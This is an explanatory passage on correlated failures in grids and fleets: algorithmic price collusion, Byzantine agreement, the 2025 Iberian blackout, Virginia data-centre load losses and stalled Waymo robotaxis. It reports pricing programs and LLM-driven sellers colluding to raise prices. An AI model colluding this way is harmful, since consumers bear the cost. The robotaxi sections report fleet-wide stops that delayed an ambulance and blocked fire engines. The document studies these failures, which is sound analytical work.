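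Eschenbaum estimated $\lambda$ at close to 1 during the evening peak when one provider ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Eschenbaum found no sign of the effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test for it. As a check, Eschenbaum replaced the batteries sharing software with 500 matched groups of batteries that did not share it, and none explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers was 5.5 million Australian dollars a year.

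This evidence is stronger than a simulation, but it depends on estimates of what each battery's stored energy was worth later in the day, and it does not show how the software produced the result. Regulators should measure the share of capacity each software provider controls, because these batteries would appear as independent competitors in ownership records.

### Does the learning algorithm matter?

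Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, object that most experiments use Q-learning, a basic method that estimates what each action will earn, and that there is little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. The results also depend on the experimental setup. In one experiment they review, collusion disappeared when programs tried enough random prices. In another, it broke down when programs moved to a market they had not trained in.

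Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that programs controlling simulated batteries could appear to collude because they had explored too little, rather than because they were sophisticated. The researchers suggest that a regulator could prevent this by intervening while the programs learn.

These objections make it hard to predict from a simulation what will happen in a given electricity market, but they do not rule out the danger of collusion. Bichler and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations where margins rose 28% in two-station areas after both stations adopted pricing software. A mixture of programs is not a reliable safeguard either, since *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers running different language models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running the same one.

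### Agreement when one agent lies

Better incentives do not help when an agent sends false messages because it is broken or an intruder controls it, so the other agents need a way to agree despite those messages. Suppose controller A has to tell controllers B, C and D whether to reduce their output or hold it steady. B, C and D tell each other what A told them, and each follows the majority of its three messages.

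If D is faulty, B has "reduce" from A, "reduce" from C and perhaps "hold" from D, so B correctly reduces, as does C. If A is faulty, it might send "reduce" to B and C but "hold" to D. After comparing messages, all three have two votes for "reduce" and one for "hold", so they still act together.

Three controllers cannot guarantee agreement if one of them may send false messages. Suppose A tells B to reduce, but C reports that A said "hold". B cannot tell whether A or C sent the false message, so it has to follow A in case A is honest, and C has to do the same. If A in fact gave them different orders, B reduces and C holds.

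In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general condition. Without authenticated messages, tolerating $f$ faulty agents requires a total of at least

$$n = 3f + 1,$$

so one faulty agent requires four in all, and two require seven. "Without authenticated messages" means that C cannot prove to B what A said. With digital signatures, C could pass on A's signed message and expose the contradiction, and three controllers would be enough if messages always arrived on time.

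If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the condition $n > 3f$ applies even when agents sign their messages. An agent can count on only $n - f$ replies, because the faulty agents may never answer. Up to $f$ of those replies may be false, so the remaining $n - 2f$ must outnumber them, which requires $n > 3f$.

Honest controllers can agree on a wrong sensor reading, so agreement does not make a decision correct. The condition also assumes a limit on how many agents fail. Four controllers with the same software may share a flaw, and then having four offers no protection. An intruder who can register new agents could also exceed the limit, so the system has to control who joins.

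### Protecting fleets of connected devices

Someone who controlled many chargers, batteries or heaters could cause a dangerous change in electricity demand. Many devices can also disconnect by accident, but deliberate misuse requires additional protection. Devices should accept only authenticated commands and signed software updates, and companies should send each update to a small group of devices first. No single account should be able to command a whole fleet.

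Limits inside each device still help if these measures fail. The random delay in British chargers spreads out a change in demand, as does a cap on how quickly a device can change its power. Such limits protect the grid only if a remote command cannot remove them. A system operator can also hold enough reserve to cover the largest fleet under one company's control, as it would for a large power station.

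A device that loses contact or receives an implausible command should return to its own safe schedule. Those schedules need to differ between devices, or the protection could itself cause a synchronised response.

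## Protective disconnection and cascading blackouts

Electrical equipment can act in unison without an intruder directing it, because most of it disconnects to protect itself when the voltage or frequency leaves a set range. This makes financial sense for each owner. If a household inverter delivering 4 kW disconnects needlessly for ten minutes, its owner loses about 10p of electricity. If a damaged inverter costs £1,000 to replace, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage is above 1 in 10,000. But this calculation leaves out the effect on the grid, which loses 4,000 MW if a million such inverters disconnect during the same disturbance.

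A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. A protective disconnection can start a cascade if it worsens the condition that triggered it. A generator that disconnects at high frequency helps correct the frequency by removing surplus power, but one that disconnects at high voltage may push the voltage up further because of its effect on reactive power.

### Reactive power and voltage

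Reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth on a grid, arises when the alternating voltage and current are slightly out of step. For a voltage $V$ and a current $I$ that are out of step by an angle $\varphi$, the useful power $P$ and the reactive power $Q$ are

$$P = VI\cos\varphi, \qquad Q = VI\sin\varphi.$$

Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar) and call $\cos\varphi$ the power factor. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. Producing reactive power raises the voltage.

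A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the amount it produces depends on the square of its voltage and hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 80 Mvar at full current, a net absorption of 20 Mvar. At half the current it absorbs only 20 Mvar and supplies a net 40 Mvar, which is why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

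Power plants can correct this by absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to keep a fixed power factor, so their reactive power $Q = P\tan\varphi$ depended on their active power $P$ and not on the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a solar farm generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs about 10 Mvar, and if it disconnects, it absorbs none. The lines that carried its power are also less loaded, so they supply more reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage for the plants still connected.

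A simple model shows when this loop runs away. Let each megawatt lost raise the voltage by $a$ kilovolts (kV), and let $b$ megawatts of generation disconnect for each extra kilovolt. An initial loss $L$ then causes a further loss of $abL$, which causes another of $(ab)^2L$, and so on. If $ab$ is below 1, the total is

$$\frac{L}{1-ab}.$$

For example, suppose losing 500 MW raises the voltage by 2 kV, so that $a = 0.004$. If 100 MW of plants disconnect for each kilovolt, the total loss stops at about 830 MW. With 200 MW per kilovolt it reaches 2,500 MW, and with 250 MW or more, plants keep disconnecting until none are left. A real grid is less regular because voltage varies from place to place. Other equipment also pushes the voltage back down, which makes $a$ smaller.

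### The blackout of 28 April 2025

This loop blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

The day began normally. Solar and wind supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, according to Bialek, and the country was exporting up to 5,000 MW. Only ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were adjusting their reactive power to control the voltage. Most of these plants were in the centre and north, while much of the solar power was in the south-west.

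From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at one unnamed solar plant. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which Iberia's generators swung against those of eastern Europe as if connected by a spring.

Operators stopped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines within Spain. Both steps reduced the load on the lines. In the example above, one line at full current absorbs a net 20 Mvar, but two lines sharing the same current supply a net 80 Mvar. Because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

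At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, within the normal European range for a 400 kV grid. The table combines the account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* with timings from Modern Power Systems.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small ones lose another 208 MW; local networks draw 317 MW more from the main grid |
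| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants generating 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing at least 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic disconnection of customers starts |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France disconnect |
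| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on the side that connects to the plants, while the 400 kV grid on its other side was at only 417.9 kV. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that the voltage controls in some of these local networks did not match what the grid needed. A problem inside one plant's own network therefore removed reactive power absorption from the shared grid.

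Small solar installations contributed, although nobody knows exactly how much. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. When a rooftop system disconnects, the house starts drawing power from the grid, which may explain part of the 317 MW. Higher voltage also makes some appliances use more power. Grid operators could neither observe nor control most of these rooftop systems. According to pv magazine, the panel could not explain some of the disconnections because fault records were missing.

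By 12:33:18 the grid had lost more than 2,500 MW, and the frequency was falling. The emergency plans disconnected customers to reduce demand, as designed. This would have helped in an ordinary power shortage, but Bialek points out that it also unloaded the lines and removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. The direct-current link kept exporting a constant amount of power to France until the end.

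The overvoltage that caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was too brief to count as a voltage violation on Europe's incident scale. Voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), and the scale records a violation only after 30 seconds.

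Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Operators restarted some areas from local power stations and others with electricity from France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Solar plants that nobody could control made the small restarted grids unstable. Some plants and local network companies also lost voice communications.

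### Many causes and a dispute over responsibility

The panel found no single cause. Besides the fixed power factors, it identified several weaknesses in voltage control:

- Some conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and paid no penalty for it.
- About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and operators had to switch reactors on by hand.
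- Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that same voltage.
- Some plants disconnected below the required voltage, or did so instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass.

The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning turbines to changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. This matters politically because critics blamed the blackout on Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, replied that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

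Cortinas is right about the technology, since inverters can control voltage and Portugal already required them to. But Spain had added wind and solar plants faster than it adapted its rules to them, so the way it ran its renewables was part of the problem. A new procedure, fully in force since 17 March 2026, allows these plants to help control voltage. Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E also identified high voltage as the cause of a blackout in North Macedonia.

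The panel left national authorities to determine legal responsibility. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, denies wrongdoing. Some power companies argue there was a "regulatory vacuum" on voltage control, but Spain's regulator, the CNMC, considers the existing rules sufficient, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*.

In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies. Ara's *The CNMC opens sanctioning proceedings following the power outage* quotes the regulator as saying that these cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies. A company may have broken a voltage rule for months without that breach contributing to the blackout on 28 April. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by early December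 the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor breaches. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

### Data centres that switch to backup power

Customers can also disconnect together. A data centre protects its computers and cooling equipment with batteries or flywheels that take over within moments if the grid's voltage drops, and with diesel generators for longer interruptions. When it switches to this backup power, the grid suddenly loses a large customer. The surplus power raises the grid's frequency, and the lighter load on the lines raises the voltage.

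On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then repeatedly reconnected it to check whether the fault had cleared. This is normal practice, because many faults on overhead lines are temporary. This one was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

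Many data centres could have stayed on the grid through a single dip by switching briefly to their batteries. But some had a control that counted dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. Most of it did not return for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

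The switches on the line and the counters in the data centres each followed a reasonable rule. Repeated reconnection restores supply quickly after a temporary fault, and three dips in a minute are good reason to expect a fourth. The large loss came from the two rules acting together, which neither the line's owner nor a data centre could have discovered by testing its own equipment.

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and the accompanying preliminary findings from the utility Dominion, the July event began at 07:56, when a cable on a 230 kV line pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. The protection correctly cleared each fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, but data centres still moved 2,970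 MW to backup power. The voltage then rose, causing another 1,099 MW to leave the grid about a minute later.

That second wave followed the same loop as in Spain, except that it disconnected customers instead of generators. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, its largest loss of this kind. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW, which matches the first wave. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, compared with a normal 60. PJM's operators lowered generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, and nobody lost power.

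PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres "are disconnecting too early". Their owners have little reason to wait, because they pay for damaged equipment or lost computing while everyone on the grid shares the risk of a blackout. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wants any new standards to reflect the limits of data centre equipment and not to single out one industry. Its vice president of energy said in May that better communication had "greatly reduced" such events in Virginia (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*). The record loss came less than three months later, so communication alone had not solved the problem.

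### How fast the frequency changes

Whether a grid survives a sudden loss depends partly on how much time its operators and automatic reserves have to respond. The spinning turbines on a grid of capacity $S$ store energy $HS$, where $H$, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the full capacity. Because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, a surplus of power $\Delta P$ initially raises the frequency $f$ at the rate

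$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency. A shortage lowers it at the same rate.

Suppose data centres drawing 3 GW disconnect from a 60-hertz grid with an inertia constant $H$ of 4 seconds. If the grid has a capacity of 60 GW, the frequency at first rises by 60 × 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 60) = 0.375 hertz per second. On a 600 GW grid, it rises by 0.0375 hertz per second. Without any response, the frequency would be half a hertz too high after 1.3 seconds on the smaller grid and after 13 seconds on the larger. A reserve that takes half a second to act, such as Britain's Dynamic Containment, would start after the frequency had risen by 0.19 hertz on the smaller grid and 0.02 hertz on the larger.

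Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which is closer in size to the larger grid, so the frequency rose by less than 0.1 hertz in July 2026. The same loss would have been more dangerous in Texas, which runs a much smaller grid of its own. Replacing turbines with inverters that do not imitate their inertia lowers $H$. The calculation does not cover voltage. Because voltage is local, a large grid protects less against voltage problems, and Spain was part of one of the world's largest grids when its voltage began to rise.

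### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

Germany once required small solar inverters to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which is 0.2 hertz above normal. The rule did little harm when solar panels were rare. As they spread, it meant that hundreds of thousands of installations would disconnect at the same time, which would be like suddenly losing a very large power station.

Suppose 10 GW of these inverters are running when a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. They all disconnect, and the surplus becomes a shortage of 9 GW. Continental Europe's grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of about 3 GW. If that grid has a capacity of 300 GW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency initially falls by about 0.19 hertz per second. Without reserves, it would reach 49 hertz in about six seconds, and automatic disconnection of customers would begin.

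Inspecting a single inverter could not have revealed this danger, because each one complied with the rule. Normal operation could not reveal it either while the frequency stayed below the 50.2 hertz threshold. That frequency is not extreme, and Britain's grid passed it during the heatwave of June 2026.

From 2012, Germany had larger existing installations adjusted to disconnect at different frequencies. If the 10 GW disconnect evenly between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz, the 1 GW surplus is gone by 50.42 hertz and nine-tenths of the inverters keep running. Newer inverters avoid the jump by reducing their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. In the same example, they would remove the surplus at 50.45 hertz without disconnecting.

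### Limits of staggered thresholds

Staggering works well for high frequency because each disconnection reduces the surplus and makes the next one less likely. It can still fail if the frequency rises so fast that it passes many thresholds before the first disconnections take effect.

High voltage is harder to manage, because each disconnection may push the voltage towards the next threshold. Staggering helps only if it spreads the thresholds widely enough to keep $ab$ below 1 in the earlier model. Suppose 3,000 MW of plants have thresholds spread evenly between 435 and 440 kV. Each kilovolt rise in that range disconnects 600 MW, so with $a = 0.004$ each loss causes another 2.4 times as large. If the thresholds were spread over 20 kV instead, each kilovolt rise would disconnect 150 MW, and each loss would cause another 0.6 times as large.

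Thresholds often can't be spread so widely, because one that is too low causes needless disconnections and one that is too high exposes equipment to damage. The panel recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do, which would leave a wider margin between normal operation and disconnection. A planned spread can also fail if thousands of owners install the same model and never change its factory settings.

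### Ride-through requirements

A ride-through requirement sets how far the voltage or frequency may deviate from normal, and for how long, before a device may disconnect. The required time is shorter for more severe disturbances. A plant might have to stay connected for only a fraction of a second when the voltage drops almost to zero, but indefinitely when it is a few percent low. This protects both the grid and the equipment, since a brief disturbance rarely causes damage but a lasting one may.

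After events such as the Blue Cut fire in 2016, when inverters in the United States disconnected too early by the thousands, PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar in 2019. Similar requirements for data centres are still in preparation. A draft by a NERC working group would start from recent Texas rules and also control how quickly data centres return to the grid, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once would cause a new disturbance.

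Spain's experience shows that a written requirement is not enough to keep plants connected. Some disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, and nobody had noticed the wrong settings in advance. Others could comply and still help little, because Spain let the grid operate up to the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect. A requirement written for one short dip may also not cover repeated dips, like those that led the Virginia data centres to disconnect in 2024.

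Staying connected may not be enough either. A solar plant that rides through high voltage at a fixed power factor avoids making the problem worse but does nothing to lower the voltage. The panel therefore recommends that plants also adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, that operators automate shunt reactors, and that small solar systems ride through high voltage. Older equipment is the hardest to address because new requirements usually apply only to new installations and refitting millions of rooftop systems is expensive.

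### Planning for the largest single loss

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large component, such as a power station or a transmission line. After the loss, the grid has to stay within safe limits and have enough reserve to replace what it lost. Engineers call this the N−1 criterion, because a grid with N components must work with N − 1. Holding enough reserve for one loss at a time is affordable, and it is usually sufficient because independent failures rarely coincide. If ten data centres each have an independent 1% chance of disconnecting during a given fault, the chance that all ten disconnect is 1 in 100 quintillion ($10^{20}$). If they share a setting that makes them all disconnect together, the chance rises to 1 in 100.

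The criterion fails when planners count components but overlook what they have in common. In July 2026 the grid could easily do without the single line it lost, but customers drawing thousands of megawatts reacted to the same dip. Planners had also prepared for losing generation, not demand. NERC compares a sudden 1,500 MW drop in data centre demand to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. In Spain, the transformer lost at Granada was carrying only 355 MW, far less than a large power station produces, but its loss endangered the grid because of what it would trigger next.

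One remedy is to treat all the devices that would disconnect in the same disturbance as a single component. In northern Virginia this component could be very large, since the data centres in Loudoun County alone draw up to about 4,250 MW. The operator could then hold more reserve, limit how much demand depends on one part of the grid, or refuse new connections until owners change the settings of their protective equipment. In May 2026 NERC urged planners to study such combined losses and to collect these settings.

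Data centre owners keep these details private, and in Spain some plant operators had no records of what their equipment did. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those during normal operation. A single solar farm that disconnects then causes no trouble by itself, but it may have the same faulty setting as many others.

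## Robotaxi fleets and failures that cross infrastructures

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in the same fleet also share faults, because they all run the same software. They rely on the same remote support staff too. The shared software and staff both mattered in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions across the city.

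### From a substation fire to a delayed ambulance

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo (2024), the worker sends information but the car stays in control. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages.

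The table combines the timeline that Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission with text messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own facilities have lost power |
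| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive replies that all the locations the mayor reported are clear |

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, which in turn had stopped the cars.

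City staff also had trouble reaching the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of city records. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises that investigation, 911 calls rose by 40% and dispatchers spent almost three hours on the phone to Waymo.

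### What the stop count leaves out

Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and ended only with outside help, such as an answer from remote staff. SFCTA reports this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is for stops, which averaged about two per car. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars were parked out of the way.

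Dividing one count by the other does not give a failure rate. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as yielding to another stationary vehicle. Conversely, a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing may count as a success.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which would be more informative than the number of stops. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, reports from Fast Company's records that the city's calls to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024. Although this is the length of the calls rather than the stops, it suggests that stops serious enough to prompt a call often last much longer than two minutes.

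Length matters because the delay to others grows with its square. Suppose a car blocks the only lane of a road for $T$ minutes, $a$ cars arrive each minute, and $c$ can leave each minute once the lane is clear. The total delay to the cars behind is

$$D = \frac{a\,c\,T^2}{2(c-a)}.$$

If 10 cars arrive each minute and 30 can leave, a two-minute stop delays other drivers by a total of 30 minutes, and a ten-minute stop delays them by 750. Five two-minute stops would therefore cause a fifth as much delay as one ten-minute stop, even though the total stopped time is the same.

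### A queue for remote help

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but has not disclosed how many were on duty or how long they needed for each request. The following example therefore uses assumed numbers. If 800 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants have 24,000 seconds of work an hour, which requires about 7 people. If each car makes ten requests an hour, the company needs about 67.

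Suppose it has 20. They can answer 2,400 requests an hour while 8,000 arrive, so the backlog initially grows by 5,600 an hour. It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another dark signal. If $W$ cars are waiting,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 10\,(800 - W) - 2400,$$

and the queue levels off at 560 cars. It passes 500 within a quarter of an hour. From then on, the average car drives for six minutes and waits for fourteen.

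| Requests per car per hour | Staff needed | Cars waiting with 20 staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | about 30 seconds |
| 4 | 27 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 34 | 320 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 67 | 560 | 14 minutes |

The wait hardly changes until each car makes about three requests an hour, and then grows quickly. This would explain how the real fleet could cope for most of the afternoon and then fail within an hour. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, similarly told the hearing that the cars met more and more dark signals as the outage continued into the evening. The stopped cars also made the streets more confusing for the cars still moving, which may have led to more requests.

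The company could hire more staff, though most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If cars with information about an outage send two requests an hour instead of ten, 14 people are enough. Waymo has taken this approach and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there don't have to request help at dark signals, as Jain explains in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

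### Why a safe stop can be unsafe for the city

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for the same reason, as the data centres in Virginia did. If each of 800 cars is stalled 1% of the time, an average of eight cars are stalled. That average is the same whether a few cars are stalled at any moment or all 800 stall together 1% of the time, so a company that tracks only the average cannot distinguish minor disruption from stalls that paralyse a city.

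In San Francisco, the shared software sent every car's requests for confirmation to the same group of people, although it had not misread the signals. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, therefore called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025). This affects the remedy, because mixing cars from several software makers would not have helped if they had all relied on one overloaded support centre. Identical cars could have kept moving if they had needed no confirmation.

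When an automated car cannot determine whether it is safe to cross, it makes sense for it to wait, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. Most of the harm from waiting falls on others, which makes it an externality. When a single car stops, other drivers can usually go round it or take the next street. When cars stop at many junctions at once, drivers have fewer ways round, and a fire engine caught in the jam may have none. According to GSMinfo's summary, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

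The industry calls a suitably safe stop a minimal risk condition. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the standard defining the term should set a minimum for what qualifies, so that pausing in a live lane would not be enough. A car could instead try to clear the junction and pull over before it waits. This moves some risk back to the car, which has to drive a short distance under uncertainty, and it works only if there is free space at the kerb.

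### Fireworks, roadworks and floods

Later incidents repeated parts of this pattern. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars blocked traffic for hours.

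A stationary robotaxi still needs power for its computers and sensors. If it uses 3 kW and has 12 kWh left, it lasts four hours. Once its battery is empty, it lengthens the jam, which drains the batteries of the electric cars behind it. As in December, the fleet worsened congestion that it had not started, and help had to arrive along the blocked roads. But this time the signals were working. The cars had run out of charge and were not waiting for an answer, so an update about dark signals could not have prevented the failure.

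The freeway incidents involved too little caution. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide in May 2026 after several had driven into closed construction zones. The transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the correction did not last. Three cars later entered an active closure on US 101, and in November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* adds that cars had tried to get round a police blockade.

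These cars did not overload a support centre or wait for permission but, as in December, one car's mistake predicted the next car's. A human driver entering a closed road is weak evidence that the driver behind will do the same, whereas a second car with the same software is likely to judge the same cones in the same way. Withdrawing only the cars involved would therefore achieve little. Waymo took its cars off freeways in all its markets, so passengers in other states lost a service because of a fault in California.

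Floods show how hard it can be to correct both kinds of error. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but a car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. By October the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). On 18 November it paused its San Francisco service because cars were stopping in flooded streets and junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The update may have made cars stop more readily for water, replacing a danger to passengers with an obstruction for everyone else, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

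### The crash record and fleet-wide updates

Waymo has a good crash record despite these failures. It told the March hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. By August it cited a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Empty trips make the benefit to passengers smaller than these figures suggest. Hatlestad reports that Waymo drove nearly half of its 121 million miles in California over 18 months without a passenger. If risk per mile is 12% of a human driver's and half the miles are empty, risk per passenger mile is 24% of that in a private car that never drives empty.

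Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that San Francisco as a whole has not become safer. Traffic injuries there rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4%, not the 2.6% the article gives. This is weak evidence against Waymo, since its cars made up only part of the traffic and injuries might have risen more without them. A better objection is that Waymo's crash figures leave out indirect harm, such as a patient getting worse in a delayed ambulance.

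Fewer crashes are also a daily benefit, while mass stoppages have been rare. On the evidence so far, it would be hard to argue that the December disruption outweighed that benefit. An earthquake would be a harder test, because injuries and fires would increase just as roads, power and telephone lines failed. Koopman argues that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

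Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once. When a human driver learns how to handle a traffic light that has gone out, only that driver improves, but Waymo can update thousands of cars. The updates for roadworks and flooding reached the whole fleet quickly but did not fully solve the problem. A faulty update would spread just as fast unless the company tried it on a few cars first.

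### Failures that pass between networks

In San Francisco, the failure spread from the grid to the traffic signals, then to the cars, the support centre and the emergency services. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled such failures mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). Their example was a 2003 blackout in Italy, where power stations and the communications network that controlled them depended on each other.

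The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each power node needs one particular communications node in order to work, and that node needs it in return. A node also has to belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The failure then proceeds in rounds:

1. Some power nodes fail at random, which cuts others off from the largest power cluster.
2. Every communications node that depended on a failed power node fails too.
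3. The communications network breaks into pieces, and nodes outside its largest cluster stop working.
4. Their partners in the power network fail, and the process repeats until nothing changes or both networks have collapsed.

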